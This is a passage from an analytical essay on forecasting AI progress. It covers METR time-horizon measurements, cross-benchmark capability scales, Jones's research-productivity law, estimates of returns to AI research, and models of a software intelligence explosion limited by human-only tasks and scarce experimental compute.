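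The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that METR put at eight hours or more, only five had lengths measured from successful human attempts. New measurements are expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the $75 to $250 an hour METR has paid, including bonuses, this would cost between $240,000 and $800,000. The best models might be passing those tasks too by the time the work was finished.

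With few informative tasks left, horizon estimates depend more on the statistical method. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, varied the treatment of human task times. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

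The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR tends to give its harder tasks to stronger people, it underestimates how long those tasks would take a typical expert, and so underestimates recent progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

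Human time may also not be a good measure of difficulty for AI. The statistician William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises with length among tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons probably rose unusually fast as models passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range.

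METR has begun to rely on other evidence for the newest systems. In its evaluation summary, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was well ahead of an earlier model on checkable tasks. It based this mainly on one exercise, derived from a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily check information from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

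### One scale from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues joined many of them into a single scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

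score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Model X scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 point below. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 points harder. Model Y, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, which puts it 1 point above that benchmark's difficulty and 2 points above Model X. The formula predicts that Model Y would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

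Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mathematics and programming also have separate scores, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 ahead in programming, by 167 to 164. A single number works well when abilities rise together, but when companies improve some abilities faster than others, the overall score depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

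We also can't tell from the index whether a two-point gain means the same amount of progress at every level. Temperature scales have equal units, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability does. We can usually tell which of two models is better but not how much better. This is a serious problem for anyone asking whether AI progress is accelerating, because the answer can depend on the measure. A horizon that doubles every four months is a steepening curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted in doublings. A third measure could show a slowdown in the same models.

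A sudden change of pace is better evidence than the shape of a curve, particularly if it appears on several measures at once. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Companies can easily train models on programming and mathematics problems because programs can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

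### Test scores and real use

METR's tasks have a clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context, unlike most jobs. METR rates each task on sixteen kinds of messiness. The average task has about three, and none has more than eight. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

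AI models can score well and still slow their users down. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so this result is weak evidence about today's tools. A later METR study with 57 programmers was less reliable, because participants chose which tasks to submit and did not report their time accurately.

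In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. Naam calculated that at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, partly because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from index scores instead of using METR's direct measurements. Impossible requests also distort the comparison. If nobody could do a fifth of what employees ask for, no model could succeed more than 80% of the time. Even so, only large errors could remove a gap of this size, and Epoch AI's trial also suggests that a gap exists.

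The length of the tasks a model can handle depends heavily on how reliable it needs to be. If b is 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 80% of tasks that take people 6.75 hours, but 99% only of tasks that take about 16 minutes. The curve is least reliable at such extremes, because METR would need hundreds of similar tasks to distinguish 99% from 97%. Brundage pointed out that a company worried about lawsuits may reject a system that usually beats people but sometimes fails in ways no person would. A company that can check answers easily may accept a 50% success rate. The same is often true of automated research, where an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work.

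Scores also depend on how much help people give the system. In Brundage's view, a result represents more progress if a beginner can obtain it than if an expert has to adapt the system to each new task. A modeller who ignores such help will overestimate how much labour AI replaces. Similarly, the share of code that AI writes, which several companies publish, doesn't show how much human work remains.

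Brundage's other concern was whether separate skills would combine in a single system. In 2015, one program could recognise images and another could process language, but a customer service job might require both at once. Brundage suggested modelling how abilities help or hinder each other. If a job needs five abilities and a system succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes 59% of cases when the failures are independent. It completes more if the failures tend to occur in the same cases.

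Today's leading models have far more skills than any system in 2015, but their strengths are uneven. Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps in many of them. This standard left out physical work and dealing with other people, and for most employees, using a computer is only one of many tasks. A model's average score can therefore rise for years while a job still needs a person because the model lacks one skill.

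### Splitting a year's progress

With estimates of training compute and efficiency, a modeller can divide a year's progress between chips and software. Growth factors multiply, so the division is easiest to calculate in doublings. Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles 2.17 times a year. In *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that software improved about 3.6-fold a year, or 1.83 doublings. Together these make four doublings a year, a 16-fold increase in effective compute, and software accounts for 46% of the doublings.

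The same split can apply to time horizons if each doubling of effective compute lengthens them by the same proportion. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow 6.9-fold in a year. Software accounts for 46% of those doublings, which multiplies horizons by 2.4, and compute multiplies them by another 2.8. A ten-hour horizon would grow to 69 hours in a year if software and compute both kept improving at these rates, and to 24 hours if only software did.

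Uncertainty about software progress makes software's share uncertain too. Tadepalli calculates a share between 31% and 71% from the confidence interval of Whitfill and colleagues. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives 40%, and the common benchmark scale gives 52%. If we count only efficiency gains that don't depend on scale, the share falls to about 6%.

All these shares describe years in which chips and software improved together. If the number of chips had stayed fixed, researchers would have had less compute for experiments and might have found fewer improvements, so the 2.4-fold increase could be too high for that case. Researchers might have found more improvements if AI had been doing much more of the research. To estimate either effect, a modeller needs an equation for how research effort produces software progress.

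## The equation for AI that improves AI

Most models of a software intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Modellers have since applied the equation to single technologies, including AI software, and then replaced the human researchers in it with AI.

### Jones's law

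The equation is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and L is the number of researchers. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher and scales the overall rate of progress.

The duplication parameter λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. In the standard version of the law, λ is at most 1.

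The difficulty parameter β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

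When β is above 0, progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones suggested that the number had kept rising because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers. If L grows by a constant percentage each year, A eventually does too, and its growth rate is λ/β times that of L. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of research effort eventually leads to r doublings of technology, so technology doubles twice if r is 2 and goes through half a doubling if r is 0.5.

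### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose AI can do all of AI research as well as people can. The number of researchers then depends on chips and software instead of hiring:

L = C·A

C is the compute available for running AI researchers, and A is the number of researchers that each unit of compute can run. Chan and colleagues estimate the possible size of this workforce from OpenAI's inference compute, which can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They divide the daily total by 500,000 to get 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

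This assumes that an AI researcher needs about as much computing power to run as today's models do. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a less favourable case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. The first AI systems to match experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one second. If so, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

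Putting C·A in place of L gives the automated version of Jones's law:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion C is fixed, so δ·C^λ is a constant and the equation has the form dA/dt = k·A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which means λ exceeds β and r exceeds 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

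Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. Doubling both parameters leaves the ratio at 2 but raises the exponent to 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 71% as long as the one before, compared with 84% for the original parameters. Progress accelerates whenever the ratio is above 1, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply.

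The amount of compute affects neither. A company with ten times as many chips makes progress 10^λ times as fast at any given level of efficiency, but the exponent stays the same. If r is below 1, a large data centre gives the company a burst of rapid progress that gradually slows.

### Counting papers

Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought illustrates the same opposing effects without algebra. A data centre starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half.

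| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

In every row, new ideas become harder to find. Progress still accelerates in the last row, because the number of papers needed rises by only half each time the number of researchers doubles. If that pattern held for every later doubling, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

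Progress can also be rapid when r is below 1. Suppose λ is 1 and efficiency first doubles in a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A government watching only the first few months might struggle to tell which path it was on, particularly if it measured efficiency poorly.

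### More researchers or better ones

When A is defined as efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

The equation also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubt that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have much effect on the world.

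The equation could underestimate progress because it leaves out gains in intelligence. A company can use its AI researchers to make AI cheaper, smarter or both, and would presumably choose the most productive mixture. Ord therefore regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

To include intelligence in the equation, we have to estimate how much more research a smarter system does. If effective research labour rises in proportion to A^c, the condition for acceleration becomes c·λ > β, or c·r > 1. For extra copies of the same system, c is 1. Chan and colleagues also assume that c is 1 when companies use better training methods to build smarter systems, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, c could be higher. If c were 1.5, an r of 0.8 would be enough for acceleration.

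Nobody has good data on c. Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence itself may have grown much more slowly than efficiency. If so, using A to measure intelligence would give a lower r.

### Estimates of r

Modellers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with that of human research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Ho and Whitfill later applied the method to language models. Tadepalli collected these and other estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden from 2025.

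| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
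| Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson, for Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but five of the seven ranges include values both above and below 1. Among the ranges from formal statistical analyses, only the one for language models, the most relevant field, lies wholly above 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate, although Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a value of 1 for it. Their central estimates for other software were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

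### Why past data leave r uncertain

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues studied the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency grew 55% a year. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran, which grew 23% a year. The ratio is 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 they got by fitting Jones's law to the full history.

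Dividing growth rates works only once both rates are steady. A new team whose size never changes has done twice as much total research by the end of its second year as by the end of its first, so its software may have improved a great deal. But its yearly effort has not grown, so the division is by zero and r comes out infinite.

Steady growth causes the opposite problem, because it reveals the ratio of λ to β but not the size of either. If efficiency and the number of researchers both double every year, λ and β must be equal, but they could both be 0.2 or both be 2. Productivity in the United States rose almost in step with the number of researchers between 1948 and 2014. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 66 yearly observations therefore give only about as much information as three would for telling λ from β. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the number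 of researchers made no difference.

For computer vision and language models, researchers have only an average rate of improvement over several years. Determining λ, β and δ requires at least four measurements of A, even if the data contain no noise. Erdil and colleagues therefore began with a very wide range of plausible values, in which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. They then used the average rate to narrow that range, so their result partly reflects the values they started with.

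Counting research effort is just as difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language models, but some important ideas came from other fields. The transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

When Ho and Whitfill count staff and experimental compute at OpenAI instead of papers, their figures give an r of about 0.96 rather than 1.89. So r for language models can be above or below 1, depending on what counts as research. The lower figure doesn't account for what happens when experimental compute stops growing. It also leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

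Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Researchers tend to move into fields that look promising, so a field can attract people because it is about to improve quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects in the chess data but did not find one.

Chan and colleagues list further biases in the estimates. Most estimates use training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running AI. The estimates may be too high because they come from years when compute was growing fast, or too low because they mostly leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run.

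Even a precise estimate would come from conditions very unlike an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested Jones's law on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but an automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The law also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, even though experiments take time to run.

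Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical work on the existing data would add little. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Randomising the budgets would remove much of the confusion between cause and effect. But testing whether the improvements work at the largest scale would take as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

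### From r to a timetable

In Chan and colleagues' example of an explosion, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The example uses an average of Ho and Whitfill's figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The growth rate is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings, when software is about 360 times as efficient as at the start.

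If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster within about a year and a half, and what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. Under the same equation, the rate of progress becomes infinite at 19 months, so the equation must fail soon after the tenfold speedup, if it has not failed already.

The timetable is more fragile than the estimate of r behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which conflicts with the idea that researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either parameter. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference, however. Keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, lower values of λ give a slower acceleration:

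| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 |

The wait is proportional to the length of the first doubling. With the 8.4-month doubling time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models, the 17 months in the first row become 32. But 4.5 months is roughly the pace of research that people still direct, and an AI workforce of millions might start faster. Eth and Davidson suggest roughly one or two months, which would shorten the wait to between four and eight months.

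### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists compared research effort with progress in several industries. In the best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies and governments put far more into research. Research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, fell by a factor of eighteen.

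The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (condensed in Harris 2024, *Summary*). He argues that AI researchers would also find the easiest improvements first and then slow down. He criticises Bostrom for writing as if roughly constant effort had kept computers improving exponentially. That would be possible only if β in Jones's law were zero, which the data on chips contradict.

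An explosion requires λ to exceed β, so it can happen even when β is above zero. In the chip data, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times in 43 years. Keeping up that pace took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. The same crude method overstated r threefold for chess, but an error of that size would still leave r above 1.

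For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a lower r of about 0.32, and a reanalysis by Erdil and colleagues gives 0.25. If AI software behaved like the whole economy, automated research would slow down quickly. But Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that the measure of research effort used affected productivity, so these low estimates deserve little more confidence than the high one.

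Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar reply to Thorstad in the comments on Harris's summary. Sevilla wrote that standard growth models include strong diminishing returns and still predict accelerating growth if AI can replace most human labour. Thorstad answered that the paper treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and that anyone who expects an explosion needs strong evidence to overcome those reasons. Both positions make the outcome depend on how large the returns are. Estimates of r are the relevant evidence, though Thorstad could fairly object that these estimates are weak.

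Another of Thorstad's reasons is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. This is a serious problem if progress depends on smarter researchers, because if each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to research effort, any β above zero eventually slows progress. It does not affect a model in which software gains are used to run extra copies, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, whatever their test scores.

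Thorstad also doubts that favourable returns would last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent systems are at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that evidence that this held at one moment does not show that it holds at every level of intelligence. Estimates of r have the same limitation, because Jones's law treats λ and β as constants and the estimates come from a short period. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and say that nobody knows how far away those limits are. On their figures, if r fell below 1 after only three doublings of efficiency, progress would peak at about 2.25 times its starting pace.

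## Limits from tasks AI cannot do and from scarce compute

The condition r > 1 describes a company in which AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. Real companies still need people for some research tasks and chips to test new ideas. If people or chips are scarce enough, progress can slow even when r is above 1.

### Capability and efficiency

In Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, a company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of inference compute. Capability, written α, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI can do. The size of the AI workforce, measured in human researchers, is efficiency times the stock of compute.

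These definitions differ slightly from everyday ones. If an AI model that already writes code starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as a gain in efficiency. Capability rises only when AI takes on a task that previously required a person.

The model uses the weak-links formula to combine the tasks. The table below uses σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, and shows total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce without AI, assuming the company divides its people and compute between tasks to maximize output.

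| Size of AI workforce relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | about 210 | about 960 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, making the AI workforce a hundred times larger raises output from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that don't become more productive come to dominate the total cost.

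Greater capability also can't make up for low efficiency. If a company's AI workforce is ten times the size of its human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to output. The company still has the equivalent of 11 workers for every person it employs, and the same AI workforce is divided among more tasks.

### The two conditions

Tadepalli uses Jones's law for the effect of research on the level of technology, A. Each 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. An explosion then requires both of these conditions:

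efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is the basic r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. Only the second condition contains σ, because the ceiling depends on how far automated tasks can make up for scarce human work.

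The lower of the two numbers determines how progress eventually behaves. If efficiency returns are 3 and capability returns are 0.8, the company soon has an enormous AI workforce, but AI takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly, so progress fades. If the numbers are the other way round, AI can soon do nearly everything, but the company can't run enough of it to keep up as improvements get harder to find.

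In this model, the share of research left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. An intelligence explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough. The model is easier to compare with evidence than one that starts from full automation, because companies can already measure how quickly they are automating research.

### From time horizons to automated research

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks along with which of them AI can do. Tadepalli therefore estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizons, in four steps:

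1. Rank research tasks by how long they take a human expert.
2. Assume that an AI model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer task.
3. Count tasks by the hours they take, so that a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. Assume that, above some length, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). Statisticians call this a Pareto tail.

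The share of work left to people is then proportional to h^(−k), where h is the time horizon. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Since 2^(−1.31) is 0.40, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people do half the work today, they will do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

The horizons in Tadepalli's data double every 131 days, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Because the chips stay fixed, the calculation includes only the 46% of that growth that comes from software. The share of work left to people therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year.

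Tadepalli calculates the returns by comparing these rates with the growth of research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. Efficiency grew at 0.92 a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Capability returns are 1.16/(0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the human ceiling about 11-fold. Both gains exceed the twofold gain needed to keep up, but the efficiency gain only barely does.

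### What the simulations found

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 draws.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the baseline because most draws use lower values of k and σ than the baseline. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, so slow efficiency gains prevented an explosion in those draws. Only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%.

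The 49% is the share of input combinations that satisfy both conditions when the inputs come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency returns are also close to 1, so modest changes to the inputs change the result substantially. If the efficiency range were centred only on the estimate based on the price of running AI models, the efficiency condition would hold in about three-quarters of draws. If research effort included experimental compute as well as staff, efficiency returns would fall to 0.80, and the condition would hold in under a third of draws.

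The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

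### Is there a single difficulty threshold?

The second step of the conversion treats a time horizon as a sharp boundary between tasks models can and cannot do, but on METR's curve, models also fail some tasks much shorter than their horizon. If b is 1 in that curve, these failed shorter tasks come to make up most of the work left to people as horizons grow, and each doubling of the horizon removes about half of the remaining work instead of 60%. With the baseline inputs, capability returns would drop from 3.45 to about 2.6, still well above 1.

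Tasks that are hard for AI for reasons unrelated to length would matter more. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days, although METR has measured horizons of up to 27 hours. Suppose AI can never do 5% of research tasks, however long its horizon becomes. Research output could then never exceed 20 times the human level if σ is 0, or about 2,200 times if σ is 0.61. Either ceiling rules out an explosion as Tadepalli defines it, since the acceleration must eventually stop, but even a 20-fold increase in research output would be dramatic.

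The estimate of k also rests on little data. Tadepalli fits the tail to tasks that took people more than four hours, but only 15 of the 96 tasks did, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Starting the tail at one hour gives a k of 0.52, which means each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. Data from METR's study of experienced programmers give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling automates 73%. Even with the lowest of these values, capability returns are about 1.4 if the other inputs stay at their baselines.

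Figures from Anthropic suggest that automation is slower than Tadepalli's conversion implies. The company sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, so the share left to people fell from 99% to 74%. Tadepalli's conversion, counting gains from both software and chips, implies a fall to about 35%. Putting Anthropic's actual rate into the formula gives capability returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

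That comparison covers one company's own ratings over five months. Staff may also have been slow to hand over work that AI could already do, in which case the figures understate how much capability grew. Still, the figures suggest that the capability condition is less secure than the 85% in the simulation implies. METR's tasks are probably a poor sample of AI research. If their lengths were representative, a 27-hour horizon would already cover about 94% of the work.

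Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would treat this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task, although many forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to drive an explosion. The model also can't represent a world where people are no longer needed.

A related limit can arise even when AI needs no help from people. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, even infinite improvement in one only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already reach 50% of the possible speed, they can become at most twice as fast. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly uses up the gains in areas where it is strong and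 progress then slows until it can improve the rest. They suggest that AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

### The case for a compute bottleneck

Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be the greater obstacle. A million AI researchers who share one company's chips can produce far more ideas than the company can test. And as improvements become harder to find, each one may take more tests.

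The argument depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experimental compute (not between different research tasks). If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits the speed of research, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with equal weight on labour and compute, progress could become at most twice as fast as today if σ is 0.5, 6 times as fast if it is 0.71, and 32 times as fast if it is 0.83.

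Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a software explosion with the same σ would end before efficiency rose tenfold. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, and nobody had estimated σ for AI companies until 2025.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt. They begin with Jones's law but replace the number of researchers with a combination of research labour and experimental compute. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, and with the stock of chips fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

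- If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, the same as r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1−γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements become easier to find as software advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. So a σ below 1 nearly rules out a software intelligence explosion in their model. Even a σ of 1 makes an explosion much harder, because r has to exceed 3 when compute's weight is about two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes this adjustment and finds that it cuts effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

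To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to changes in the price of compute relative to wages. If this relative price halves, a company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will double its compute per employee when σ is 1, but won't change it when σ is 0. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

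They then fitted two versions of the model. In the first, the research input is the amount of compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it that compute's share of research spending rose. This pattern gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.

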